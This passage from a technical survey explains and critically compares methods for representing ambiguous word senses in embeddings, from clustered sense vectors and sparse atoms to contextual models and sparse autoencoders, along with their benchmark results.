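2. Represent each occurrence of an ambiguous word by the vectors of its neighbours, cluster the occurrences, and replace the word in the corpus with a numbered token for its cluster, such as *bank1* or *bank2*.
3. Train again on the relabelled corpus, so that each numbered token gets its own vector.

This is close to the thought experiment behind the Linearity Assertion, with a clustering program in place of the person who labels the senses. The program is less reliable than a person, and the second training run can't correct its mistakes. Neelakantan and colleagues list the nearest words to the ten vectors this method learned for *plant*. One vector is near *facility*, *expansion* and *corporation*, which fits the factory sense, but another is near *robust*, *belong*, *pitcher*, *comprises* and *eagles*.

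### Choosing the sense during training

Neelakantan and colleagues combined clustering and training in a modified version of word2vec. For every word, the program stores a global vector, which it uses when the word is a neighbour of another word. It also stores K sense vectors and K cluster centres. At each position in the text, it does the following:

1. Average the global vectors of the neighbours, up to five words on either side.
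2. Select the sense whose cluster centre has the highest cosine with this average.
3. Update that centre to include the new context.
4. Adjust the selected sense vector, and the global vectors of the neighbours, so that they better distinguish real neighbours from random words.

The choice of sense improves as the vectors improve. But the program gives every word the same number of senses, three in the main experiments. For *plant*, it learned one vector for factories and power stations and two for botany, one of them near the names of plant families such as *asteraceae*.

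A second version lets the number of senses grow. It creates a new sense when the cosine between a context and every existing centre is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold to −0.5, so the context must be more than 120 degrees from every centre. Three directions cannot all be more than 120 degrees from each other, so a third sense can appear only after the first two centres have moved closer together. The number of senses therefore depends partly on the order in which the program processes the contexts. *Plant* ended up with four senses, including one for power stations.

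Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, made the decision probabilistic. They used the Chinese restaurant process, in which each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts another one. An occurrence of a word joins an existing sense with a probability proportional to

(number of earlier occurrences with that sense) × (how well the sense fits the context)

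and starts a new sense with a probability proportional to a constant γ times the fit of a new sense. If one sense has 900 occurrences so far and another has 100, a context must fit the rarer sense nine times as well to have an equal chance of joining it. AdaGram, which Bartunov and colleagues introduced in 2015, builds a closely related assumption into a probabilistic version of word2vec.

### Comparing words that have several vectors

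With one vector per word, the similarity of two words is a single cosine. With three per word, there are nine cosines to choose from or combine. Neelakantan and colleagues describe three ways to do so:

- The plain average gives all pairs of senses the same weight and ignores the context.
- The weighted average multiplies each cosine by the probability of both senses in their contexts.
- The hard choice uses only the most probable sense of each word.

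Suppose *shore* has one sense, and *bank* has a river sense whose cosine with *shore* is 0.8 and a financial sense whose cosine with *shore* is 0.1. In a sentence where the river sense has a probability of 0.9, the plain average is 0.45, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the hard choice gives 0.8.

The two averages keep the senses less separate than they seem to. If all sense vectors have length 1, their cosines are inner products, and the weighted average of all pairs equals

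(Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ) · (Σⱼ qⱼ tⱼ)

where sᵢ and tⱼ are the sense vectors of the two words, and pᵢ and qⱼ are their probabilities. This is the inner product of two weighted sums. The plain average is the same formula with equal weights, so it merges the senses of each word into one vector that never changes with the context. The weighted average also merges them, but with weights that depend on the sentence. Li and Jurafsky describe their own weighted version as another form of one vector per word. Only the hard choice compares individual senses.

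### Senses as directions that contexts share

The methods so far represent a context by an average, but Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2016), in *Geometry of Polysemy*, represent it by a subspace. They take about ten words on either side of the target word, leave out function words like *the*, and find the three-dimensional subspace that best fits the vectors of the remaining words. A few dimensions can capture much of the variation in a context. A four-dimensional subspace nearly always captured at least half of the variance of about 21 word vectors, while for random vectors it would capture about 20 percent.

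They hypothesized that all the context subspaces for one sense of a word nearly contain a common direction. They first checked this on *typhoon*, which has only one meaning. The cosine between its vector and the subspace of a context averaged 0.69 over 14,829 contexts from Wikipedia, compared with 0.31 for random contexts. For *crane*, they found one shared direction among contexts about machines and another among contexts about birds.

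To find these directions, they adapted k-means into an algorithm called K-Grassmeans. It starts with K random directions and assigns each context's subspace to the closest one. It then replaces each direction with the one that best fits the subspaces assigned to it, and repeats.

The same distances give a probability for each sense of a word in a new sentence. For *columbia* in a sentence about a planned school of music in the District of Columbia, the program gave the District a probability of 0.70 and the university 0.13. Mu and colleagues attribute the university's 0.13 to the words *school* and *new york city*, since the method ignores word order.

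However, the shared directions work poorly as sense vectors. Two picked at random have an average cosine of 0.89, compared with 0.13 for two word vectors, so they evidently have a large component in common. Average contexts have a similar problem, which Arora and colleagues correct with the matrix A. Mu and colleagues instead use the directions to label the corpus with senses, then run word2vec on the labelled text. They either give each occurrence its most probable sense, with a special label for doubtful cases, or draw a sense at random according to the probabilities.

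*Topology of Word Embeddings* (Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius, 2020) describes ambiguity without learning any sense vectors. It treats meanings as points in a smooth space, and a word with several meanings as several of those points glued together. Removing such a word should leave its neighbours in separate groups. The paper measures this separation using a word's 50 nearest neighbours. The measure's correlation with the number of senses was 0.42 for 100 ambiguous words but only 0.09 for 62,049 words in WordNet, so it is a poor guide to how many senses a typical word has.

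### What each design costs

The methods differ in how much work they need beyond training an ordinary embedding, and in what they store.

| Method | Work on the corpus | Stored for each word | Number of senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster, relabel and retrain | Two training runs and a clustering of every ambiguous word's contexts | K sense vectors | Fixed |
| Choose senses during training | One longer training run | K sense vectors, K centres and a global vector | Fixed or growing |
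| K-Grassmeans | Two training runs and a clustering of subspaces | K directions and K sense vectors | Fixed |
| Sparse coding | None after ordinary training | One vector and five weights | Up to five atoms |

Neelakantan and colleagues compared training times on about a billion words. With 50 numbers per vector, their method took one hour, compared with 168 hours for Huang and colleagues' method and 20 minutes for ordinary word2vec. With 300 numbers, their method took six hours and word2vec took an hour and a half. Their method's speed makes it practical to give sense vectors to many more words than the 6,000 or so, mostly common ones, that Huang and colleagues covered.

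For a vocabulary of 60,000 words, one 300-number vector per word takes 18 million numbers. If every word has three senses and the program chooses among them during training, training takes seven vectors per word, or 126 million numbers. The 2,000 atoms take only 600,000 numbers, and the weights, stored with labels showing which atom each belongs to, take another 600,000.

Clustering each word separately also leaves the senses of different words unconnected, whereas a shared atom links them. Reisinger and Mooney had already suggested linking senses across words. But word-by-word clustering can make finer distinctions than 2,000 shared atoms allow. Mu and colleagues' program separated three senses of "air": being on the air, the air above the ground, and air as a mixture of gases.

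### Choosing an atom for each occurrence

A list of atoms says which subjects a word is associated with, but not which one applies in a given sentence. Arora and colleagues use Bayes' rule to find out. They assume that once the atom a is known, the word w and the surrounding text c are independent, so p(w, c | a) = p(w | a) p(c | a). Multiplying by p(a), and rewriting each factor with Bayes' rule, gives

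p(a | c, w) ∝ p(a | w) p(a | c) / p(a)

They estimate the three terms as follows:

- p(a | w) comes from the weight of the atom in the word's sparse code. By Theorem 2, these weights should be roughly proportional to how often the word is used in each sense.
- p(a | c) is approximately exp(v_a · v_c), up to a constant, where v_a is the atom and v_c is the SIF embedding of the text.
- p(a) is the average of p(a | c) over random texts.

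Dividing by p(a) prevents an atom from getting a high probability just because it fits most texts fairly well. Suppose the weights for *tie* give the clothing atom a probability of 0.7 and the football atom 0.3. If a text makes the clothing atom half as likely as usual and the football atom four times as likely, the products are 0.35 and 1.2. After normalization, the football atom has a probability of 0.77, even though the football sense is the rarer one.

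The final vector for the occurrence is the average of the atoms, weighted by these probabilities. To sort texts by sense, Arora and colleagues apply k-means to the vectors, using inner products instead of distances. This clustering partly compensates for senses spread over several atoms. For example, two season atoms for *spring* can end up in one cluster if they point in similar directions.

The first term is the least reliable, because the evidence for Theorem 2's exact proportions is mixed. An error in this term matters most when the text contains few clues.

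### Sorting passages by sense

SemEval 2010, a competition for language-processing systems, included a test of word sense induction. The organizers provided 8,915 passages, each containing one of 100 ambiguous words (50 nouns and 50 verbs). A program had to group the passages for each word by sense, without being told how many senses the word had.

Two scores measure agreement with the human grouping. The V-measure is high when each cluster contains passages with a single sense and each sense falls in a single cluster. The paired F-score measures how well the program decided which pairs of passages belong together. Both can mislead, because putting every passage in its own cluster gives the highest V-measure in the table below, and putting all of them in one cluster gives the highest F-score.

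Jakubowski and colleagues therefore rank methods by the product of the two scores. The table includes UoY, a graph-based program that Korkontzelos and Manandhar entered in the original competition. The letter k stands for the number of clusters.

| Method | V-measure | F-score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| UoY | 15.7% | 49.8% | 0.078 |
| Jakubowski and colleagues | 17.5% | 42.0% | 0.074 |
| Mu and colleagues, k = 5 | 14.5% | 44.1% | 0.064 |
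| Arora and colleagues, k = 5 | 11.5% | 46.4% | 0.053 |
| Arora and colleagues, k = 4 | 9.9% | 51.9% | 0.051 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 9.0% | 47.3% | 0.043 |
| Mu and colleagues, k = 2 | 7.3% | 57.1% | 0.042 |
| Arora and colleagues, k = 3 | 7.4% | 55.8% | 0.041 |
| Huang and colleagues | 10.6% | 38.1% | 0.040 |
| Arora and colleagues, k = 2 | 6.1% | 58.6% | 0.036 |
| Every passage separate | 31.7% | 9.0% | 0.029 |
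| All passages together | 0% | 63.4% | 0 |

The atoms did about as well as the methods with separate sense vectors. They beat the method of Huang and colleagues on both V-measure and F-score with k = 5, and that of Neelakantan and colleagues on both with k = 4. Compared with the method of Mu and colleagues, they had a lower V-measure and a higher F-score at both k = 2 and k = 5. The paper's text reverses the k = 2 comparison, so the results here follow its table. UoY, a system several years older, had a higher product of the two scores than any of these embedding methods.

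Jakubowski and colleagues came second with a simple program that clusters the 5,000 words nearest to the target word's single vector, then assigns each passage to the cluster whose words overlap most with its own. They trained their vectors only on the 65 million words supplied with the task, while Arora and colleagues and Mu and colleagues used Wikipedia. A method based on the neighbours of a single vector can therefore compete with methods that learn one vector per sense.

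All the scores are low, partly because the task requires fine distinctions. Mu and colleagues point out that it divides the noun *guarantee* into four senses that all amount to a formal promise. They built an easier test from 50 words in the police lineup, using 6,567 passages from Wikipedia. With five clusters, their method's V-measure rose to 34 percent and its F-score to 58 percent. They did not report results for the atoms on that test.

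### Rating similarity in context

The other common test is Stanford's Contextual Word Similarities (SCWS), which Huang and colleagues created. It has 2,003 pairs of words. Each word appears in a sentence or short passage, and each pair has similarity ratings from ten people. A method's score is the rank correlation between the similarities it computes and the average ratings.

Arora and colleagues report a score of 0.652 for the atoms, just below 0.657 for Huang and colleagues and above 0.622 for ordinary word2vec. They stress that their method used existing word vectors, while Huang and colleagues trained new sense vectors on the corpus. But the scores they compare do not all combine senses in the same way. The table adds the scores from the other papers.

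| Method | Score Arora and colleagues list | Weighted average of senses | Hard choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 0.567 | 0.693 | 0.573 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0.261 |
| Arora and colleagues | 0.652 | 0.652 | not reported |
| Mu and colleagues, k = 2 | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.637 |
| word2vec | 0.622 | one vector | one vector |
| GloVe | 0.573 | one vector | one vector |

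The 0.567 score for Neelakantan and colleagues matches a hard-choice score that Mu and colleagues measured when they retested those vectors. With a weighted average, the same vectors scored 0.678 in the retest, and Neelakantan and colleagues' own best score was 0.693. The atoms also use a weighted average, so the fair comparison puts them behind the vectors from both Huang and colleagues and Neelakantan and colleagues.

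The advantage over ordinary word2vec is also uncertain. Neelakantan and colleagues trained 300-dimensional word2vec vectors without separate senses, and these scored 0.652, the same as the atoms. Li and Jurafsky's word2vec vectors scored 0.646 when trained on 1.1 billion words and 0.664 when trained on 120 billion. Differences in training data and settings can therefore matter as much as the treatment of senses.

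Most SCWS pairs consist of two different words, and a good general measure of similarity handles many of them without separating senses. The 241 pairs in which the same word appears in two contexts are a better test of sense separation, because a single vector per word would give them all a similarity of 1. Even methods designed to separate senses gave poor estimates of how far the two uses differ. Mu and colleagues' best score on these pairs was 0.27, with five senses per word, and Neelakantan and colleagues' vectors scored about 0.2.

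Mu and colleagues also repeated the police lineup and added a baseline that the original comparison lacked, which used only ordinary word2vec vectors. It did as well as the atoms. The two methods mostly succeeded and failed on the same words, which makes sense because the score for the atoms includes the similarity to the word's own vector. Mu and colleagues' sense vectors did slightly better than both. The lineup result is compatible with a single vector containing a word's senses, but it doesn't show that splitting the vector into atoms helps to find them.

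They also objected to the Linearity Assertion itself. When they created many artificial words at once, each by merging two to five real words, the linear fit worsened quickly. They blamed the 2016 proof's assumption that no neighbour occurs near both of the merged words, which becomes less plausible as more of the vocabulary is ambiguous. The 2018 proof drops that assumption, and in the later pseudoword test the fit for GloVe held up at 1,000 merged pairs but not at 30,000.

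### Why higher similarity scores may have nothing to do with senses

Sense vectors had usually scored higher than single vectors on word similarity tests, and researchers took this as evidence that sense vectors captured ambiguity. *Coming to Your Senses* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2018) tested whether correct sense labels improve these scores.

They needed corpora in which the true sense of each occurrence was known. One was OntoNotes, with 1.5 million words and human sense labels. They made the others by merging pairs of frequent words in Wikipedia and using the original word as the sense label. Some pairs were random, and others were chosen to resemble the related senses of real ambiguous words. They trained word2vec on each corpus once with the labels and once without. They then compared the plain average of a word's labelled sense vectors with the single vector learned without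 labels.

| Corpus | WordSim-353, one vector | WordSim-353, sense average | SCWS, one vector | SCWS, sense average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 0.447 | 0.413 | 0.640 | 0.626 |
| Wikipedia, random pairs | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.643 | 0.552 |
| Wikipedia, realistic pairs | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.659 | 0.657 |

WordSim-353 is an older set of word pairs that people rated without any context. True sense labels lowered the score in all six comparisons, though one drop was tiny. Small samples might explain the result on OntoNotes, where dividing a word's occurrences among its senses leaves few for each vector, but they are unlikely to explain the results for frequent words in Wikipedia.

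Dubossarsky and colleagues then assigned senses at random. They did this for two published methods, Li and Jurafsky's and a 2017 method by Mancini and colleagues that takes its senses from a dictionary database. For each method, they shuffled the sense labels among the occurrences but kept the number of occurrences with each sense the same. They also gave random labels to an ordinary word2vec corpus. The table shows the SCWS scores, with the single vector first and the sense average second.

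| Method | Original labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Jurafsky | 0.589 → 0.662 | 0.574 → 0.662 |
| Mancini and colleagues | 0.572 → 0.621 | 0.624 → 0.652 |
| Ordinary word2vec | none | 0.657 → 0.673 |

The averages improved on the single vectors even though the random labels contain no information about meaning. For ordinary word2vec, the gain nearly equals the one Neelakantan and colleagues had reported for real clusters, from 0.655 to 0.672. On WordSim-353, random labels helped the two published methods just as much, but not ordinary word2vec, whose score fell from 0.700 to 0.698.

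These results are strong evidence that higher averages don't prove a method has found senses. The reason for the gains is less certain. Dubossarsky and colleagues suggest that the cosine of two average vectors omits the covariance between the words' contexts, and that comparing vectors from several samples can restore it. But the plain average covers all pairs of senses, so by the identity above it equals the inner product of two averages and also omits the covariance. A simpler possibility is that averaging several separately trained vectors cancels some of the noise in each.

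The lower scores in the first experiment show only that a plain average of the sense vectors is a bad way to measure similarity. The average weights every sense equally, which gives a rare sense far more influence than it has in an ordinary vector. The scores do not show what would happen if a program used the true label to select the right sense for each sentence in SCWS.

### Adding the vectors of neighbouring words

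In *One Representation per Word*, Kober, Weeds and colleagues (2017) asked whether a program needs sense vectors once it combines words into phrases. They compared single vectors from word2vec with SensEmbed, which Iacobacci and colleagues trained on automatically labelled text. In both cases, they represented a phrase by the sum of its words' vectors.

For word2vec, the words nearest to *river* plus *bank* included *creek* and *lake*, and those nearest to *bank* plus *account* included *accounts* and *citibank*. The Linearity Assertion could explain this. If v_bank contains a river part and a financial part, adding v_river strengthens the river part and leaves the financial part unchanged. The sum is then closer to *creek*, which matches both words, than to *loan*, which matches only the financial part of *bank*.

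On 324 pairs of short phrases, word2vec's similarity scores had an average correlation of 0.46 with human ratings. SensEmbed reached 0.37 when using the most similar combination of senses, and 0.39 when averaging all combinations. Using the most similar senses often made unrelated phrases look alike. For *wave hand* and *leave company*, this method gave a similarity of 0.42, while manually chosen senses gave 0.08 and people's ratings corresponded to 0.20.

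Kober and colleagues also designed a test of sense discrimination. A program is given a sentence with an ambiguous word and must choose, from two to five other sentences, the one that uses the word in the same sense. In one example, *black smear campaign* belongs with *black hatred*, not with *black mood*, *black humour* or *black coffee*. The table shows the accuracy for nouns with five options, when the program used four words on either side.

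| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 19% |
| Number of shared context words | 45% |
| SensEmbed | 53% |
| SensEmbed with automatic sense labels | 54% |
| word2vec | 57% |

The single vectors did at least as well as the sense vectors, and giving SensEmbed the probable sense in each sentence hardly helped. Kober and colleagues conclude that adding word vectors recovers sense information from a single vector per word remarkably well.

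The study is better evidence that its tasks do not need sense vectors than that a single vector contains the senses. Every option in the test contains the same ambiguous word, so its vector is part of every sum. The options differ mainly in the surrounding words, and counting shared words already gave 45 percent. The word2vec program could have succeeded even if the ambiguous word's vector had contained only its most common sense. Adding up the context words without the ambiguous word would show how much its vector contributes, but Kober and colleagues do not include that comparison. The neighbours of *river* plus *bank* have the same problem, since *creek* and *lake* are near *river* anyway.

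### Tasks where sense vectors did help

Li and Jurafsky made the best case for separate vectors by testing them as inputs to other programs. They joined each word's ordinary 50-number vector to a 50-number vector for its sense in the sentence, computed as a weighted average. Because this doubles the length of the input, they compared the combined vectors with ordinary 100-number vectors. The last column gives the results for ordinary 300-number vectors.

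| Task | Ordinary, 100 numbers | With senses, 100 numbers | Ordinary, 300 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| The same, with an LSTM | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.850 |
| Names of people, places and organizations | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.774 |
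| Positive or negative phrases | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.854 |

The improvement was statistically significant for only the first three rows. These tasks plausibly depend on word senses. *Tie* is a noun in one sense and a verb in another, and a single misunderstood word can change how closely related two sentences seem. Judging whether a review is positive depends more on words like *good* and *bad*, whose senses tend to be all favourable or all unfavourable.

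Using longer ordinary vectors was usually the simpler solution. With 300 numbers, they equalled or beat the sense vectors in every row except the one for the LSTM. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sentence word by word and controls what it keeps in memory. With this network, the benefit of the sense vectors was no longer significant. Li and Jurafsky suspect that such a network can extract the relevant part of a mixed vector by itself. They acknowledge that a better way of learning or selecting senses might show larger benefits.

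### From fixed senses to contextual vectors

Later language models are built around this extraction. Models such as ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. *Bank* gets a different vector in each sentence about rivers or loans, so nobody has to decide in advance how many senses it has. Jakubowski and colleagues left such models out of their analysis because, they write, these models at least partly resolve the problem of ambiguous words.

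The vectors for individual occurrences still contain information about how many senses a word has. *Unsupervised Word Polysemy Quantification with Multiresolution Grids of Contextual Embeddings* (Xypolopoulos, Tixier and Vazirgiannis, 2020) estimates this from the geometry of a word's contextual vectors, without any sense labels. The resulting ranking of words by ambiguity correlated well with six rankings derived from human-made sources, including WordNet and the Oxford dictionary. The method can also pick out sentences that illustrate a word's different senses, much as Arora and colleagues did with atoms.

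Hewitt and colleagues returned to explicit sense vectors in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). A Backpack learns several vectors for each word in its vocabulary, 16 in the main experiments, and these stay the same in every sentence. A transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, reads the text and decides only how much weight each vector gets. The representation at position i is

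oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ αᵢⱼₖ sₖ(xⱼ)

where sₖ(xⱼ) is the k-th sense vector of the word at position j, and the weights αᵢⱼₖ are zero or positive. As in the Linearity Assertion, the result is a nonnegative weighted sum of sense vectors. But the sum runs over all the words read so far, and its weights depend on the text instead of on how common each sense is.

The model predicts the next word from a linear function of oᵢ, so each sense vector always raises and lowers the scores of the same words, in proportion to its weight. Hewitt and colleagues could therefore inspect a vector's effect directly and edit the vector to change the model's output. The vectors came to represent different aspects of a word, such as related words or the words likely to follow it. Training did not assign them to dictionary meanings. A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as a standard transformer with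 124 million.

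## The same decomposition applied to neural network activations

A neural network processes its input in steps, and each step produces a vector of numbers called activations. Sparse coding works on any collection of vectors, so it can also decompose activations. Gabriel Goh tried this in 2016, the same year Arora and colleagues first posted their paper.

### Atoms for faces and captions

In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh (2016) studied networks in which an encoder compresses the input into one vector and a decoder produces the output from that vector alone. Earlier work had shown that some directions in such vectors have a meaning. For example, if we average the vectors of several smiling faces and add the result to the vector of another face, the decoder produces that face with a smile. Goh conjectured that the whole vector is a sum of a few such directions. He cited Arora and colleagues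 as evidence of this structure in word2vec, and used K-SVD to look for it in two networks.

The first network compresses photographs of celebrities' faces and rebuilds them. Its atoms controlled attributes such as head angle, lighting, facial hair, sunglasses and face shape. When Goh rebuilt a face one atom at a time, the first few atoms produced a generic face and later ones added the details that made it recognizable. He could also search the photographs by atom, for example to find people wearing sunglasses.

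The second network, NeuralTalk2, writes captions for pictures. One picture's vector contained an atom for black-and-white photographs and another for people with umbrellas. The atoms also helped explain some poor captions. For a picture of a keyboard and Lego figures, the caption mentioned only computer equipment, but the vector also contained an atom for skateboarders, apparently because of the figures.

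Adding atoms did not always produce a caption that combined their meanings. When Goh added an atom for statues to one for snowboarding, the network generated a caption about a statue of a man riding a horse. He suggests that its training data included no statues on snowboards. The vector may therefore be a simple sum of atoms even though the decoder responds to it nonlinearly.

Nearly all the large weights in the captioning network were positive, as they were for word vectors. Goh attributes this to the network's vectors having no negative entries. Word vectors do have negative entries, so this cannot explain Arora and colleagues' result. The face atoms had meaningful negative weights as well as positive ones.

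Goh judged the atoms by looking at examples and reported no score. In the picture with the umbrella, he left out two atoms with small weights that he considered misclassifications, much like the opera atom for *tie*. He left open whether the sparse structure came from the data or the network's design, and whether it existed in every layer. He also did not know whether the network actually represented its input as a sum of a few atoms or whether such a sum was only a good approximation.

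### Sentence vectors from an autoencoder

In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) added a numerical test. They trained a network to compress a sentence into 500 numbers and reconstruct it from them, then used K-SVD to find 2,000 atoms. They did this separately for more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue and more than 600,000 picture captions.

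To measure whether an atom has a clear subject, they took the ten sentences in which it had the largest weights and averaged the similarity of all pairs. The similarity score is based on distances between the word2vec vectors of the words in each sentence. It is negative, and values closer to zero mean greater similarity. The table compares the atoms with the 500 entries of the original vectors.

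| Representation | Captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 |
| Original 500 entries | −3.00 | −1.85 |
| K-SVD, 100 atoms per sentence | −3.08 | −1.99 |
| K-SVD, 15 atoms per sentence | −2.86 | −1.88 |
| Network trained with 15 nonzero entries | −2.86 | −1.76 |

With 15 atoms per sentence, K-SVD gave more coherent groups of captions, which are simple descriptions of scenes, than the original vector entries did, but slightly less coherent groups of film dialogue. Trifonov and colleagues report that sparse methods make sentence vectors easier to interpret, but for K-SVD these scores support that only on the captions.

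The network in the last row did better on dialogue. During training, it kept only the 15 largest entries of each vector and set the others to zero, so the decoder had to learn to work with a sparse code. K-SVD instead has to find sparse structure in vectors that a network learned without this constraint.

Sparse coding also discarded useful information. When the researchers gave simple classifiers the K-SVD weights instead of the original vectors, performance fell on all eleven tasks. With 15 atoms, accuracy at identifying question types dropped from 77.6 to 70.2 percent. On one test of how closely two sentences are related, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.61 to 0.33.

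### Separating the senses of *left*

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun decomposed a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, instead of one vector per word or sentence. They contrast this with an earlier decomposition of the one vector for *apple*, which had a weight of 0.16 on an atom for fruit and 0.22 on an atom for mobile devices and computing. In BERT, the language model they studied, *apple* has a different vector in each sentence and at each of the 12 layers.

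They learned one dictionary for all layers because each layer of BERT adds its results to the vector it receives, so information from an early layer can persist in later ones. They required the weights to be zero or positive and penalized their sum. They also gave frequent words less influence on the atoms, since *the* would otherwise have dominated the training data.

One atom became specific to the verb sense of *left* in later layers. At layer 0, where BERT has not yet used the context, the atom had about the same average weight whether *left* was a verb or not. At layer 2 it was stronger for the verb, and by layer 4 its weight separated verb uses from other uses almost completely.

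To measure this, Yun and colleagues used a corpus in which people had labelled every word's part of speech. A classifier that used only this atom's weight at layer 4 identified the verb *left* with an F1 score of 96.5. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older program scored 94.1. The comparison favours the atom somewhat, because its classifier handled only *left*, while the other two programs label all words.

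*Left* is also an easy case, since grammar alone distinguishes the verb from the direction. Other atoms separated senses less cleanly. The researchers describe one as *light* in the sense of what makes things visible, but its highest-weighted occurrences include a light-brown Volkswagen and pirates portrayed in a sympathetic light. Another, which they describe as *park* used as a name, was also active for *theme park*. Some atoms were not specific to one word. One was active for *tree*, *plant* and similar words, much like a discourse atom.

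In higher layers, many atoms represented patterns in the text instead of word meanings. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as inches to centimetres. None of the 200 occurrences with the largest weights fitted this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5 percent did at layer 8 and 95.5 percent at layer 10. Another atom responded to repeated phrases, whatever the words were.

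### From alternative meanings to features present together

In a language model, the sum over senses applies mainly to the input embedding, which still has one vector for each word or piece of a word. Yun and colleagues found that the senses of *left* are indistinguishable in this embedding, but they did not test whether the input vector is a weighted sum of sense vectors.

The word vector for *tie* combines clothing and football senses, though hardly any occurrence of the word uses both. In the later layers, a vector represents a single occurrence and can leave out the irrelevant sense. Its atoms describe things that are all true of that occurrence, for example that *tie* is a noun, the text is about football and the sentence is in the past tense.

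In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball. The result was close to the vector for a picture showing both. They found the same for a dog and a cat, and across ten examples the similarity was greater than chance would explain. The paper places Arora and colleagues' sparse coding of word vectors in the same line of research as the later work on language models. Both use the same mathematics, but what the atoms have in common differs.

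Averaging a word's vectors over many occurrences combines the word's different senses again, each weighted by its share of the occurrences, as with average contexts. This weighting holds exactly for any average, whereas Theorem 2 makes a stronger claim about a vector that training produced.

Many sentence embeddings are averages too, taken over the vectors of the words in the sentence. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, use this to decompose a sentence. If the vector of word t is the sum of atoms d_k with weights z_t,k, the sentence vector s is the sum of the same atoms with average weights:

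s = Σₖ z̄ₖ dₖ, where z̄ₖ is the average of z_t,k over the words t

An atom with a weight of 1 in all ten words of a sentence therefore has the same average weight as an atom with a weight of 10 in only one word, so the two patterns can't be distinguished from the sentence vector s. To measure an atom's contribution to the sentence, the researchers multiply its average weight by its inner product with s. If the atoms reproduce s exactly, these contributions add up to the squared length of s.

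Tehenan and colleagues tested three sentence embedding models on 20,000 sentences. A linear classifier identified a word's part of speech from its vector with up to 89 percent accuracy, and a nonlinear one reached 94 percent. In the dictionary for one of the models, one atom was active mainly for adjectives and another for numerals. But they had trained the dictionary to predict parts of speech as well as reproduce the vectors, so they were likely to find such atoms. Their best dictionary for that model had only 64 atoms, compared with the 2,000 used for word vectors.

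### A trained encoder in place of a search

A language model produces a new vector for every piece of text it reads, at every layer. K-SVD searches for the best atoms for each vector separately, which seemed impractical for billions of them. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, instead used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that calculates all the weights for a vector x in one step, then rebuilds the vector from them:

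f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the weights f(x) cannot be negative. The columns of the matrix W_dec are the atoms, which researchers in this field usually call features. The other matrix and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are also learned. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f(x))

where a larger λ makes more of the weights zero. The number of nonzero weights can vary from one vector to another, whereas K-SVD sets a fixed limit.

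Bricken and colleagues had a second reason for avoiding older methods, quoted in a Stanford AI Lab blog post. They worried that such methods might be "too strong" and find features that "the model itself cannot access". Finding the exact sparse code is NP-hard, so the network can hardly be doing that itself. The concern is reasonable if the goal is to learn which features a network uses, but even the features a simple encoder finds may not be ones the network uses.

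The two-dimensional example from the section on sparse coding shows how an encoder can be less accurate than a search. The atoms were A₁ = (1, 0), A₂ = (0, 1) and A₃ = (0.6, −0.8), and the vector for *trousers* was (4, 1). A greedy search with two atoms finds 4A₁ + A₂, which is exact. The simplest encoder uses the vector's inner product with each atom as that atom's weight. The weights are 4, 1 and 1.6, and the sum 4A₁ + A₂ + 1.6A₃ equals (4.96, −0.28) instead of (4, 1). A₃ gets a positive weight only because it points partly in the same direction as A₁. A search subtracts the contribution of A₁ before it considers other atoms, while an encoder has to learn weights and thresholds that prevent such errors for all vectors at once.

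The dictionaries also became much larger. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used 24,576 features in its standard setup for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

| Work | One vector per | Entries per vector | Atoms | Nonzero weights per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | word | 300 | about 2,000 | up to 5 |
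| Trifonov and colleagues | sentence | 500 | 2,000 | 15 to 100 |
| Minegishi and colleagues | word occurrence | 768 | 24,576 | 531 |

Only 531 of the 24,576 weights are nonzero, but that is still more than two thirds of the number of entries in the vector. These are too many to read as a short list of meanings, unlike the five atoms for *tie*.

### Testing sparse autoencoders on ambiguous words

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether these features distinguish the senses of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences, each pair sharing a word, such as *space* in "outer space" and in the space between someone's teeth. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. They compared only the word's strongest feature in each sentence, which should be the same if the word's meaning is the same and different otherwise.

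The table gives their results for sparse autoencoders that other researchers had published for three language models. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

| Language model | Same strongest feature when the meaning is the same | Same strongest feature when the meaning differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

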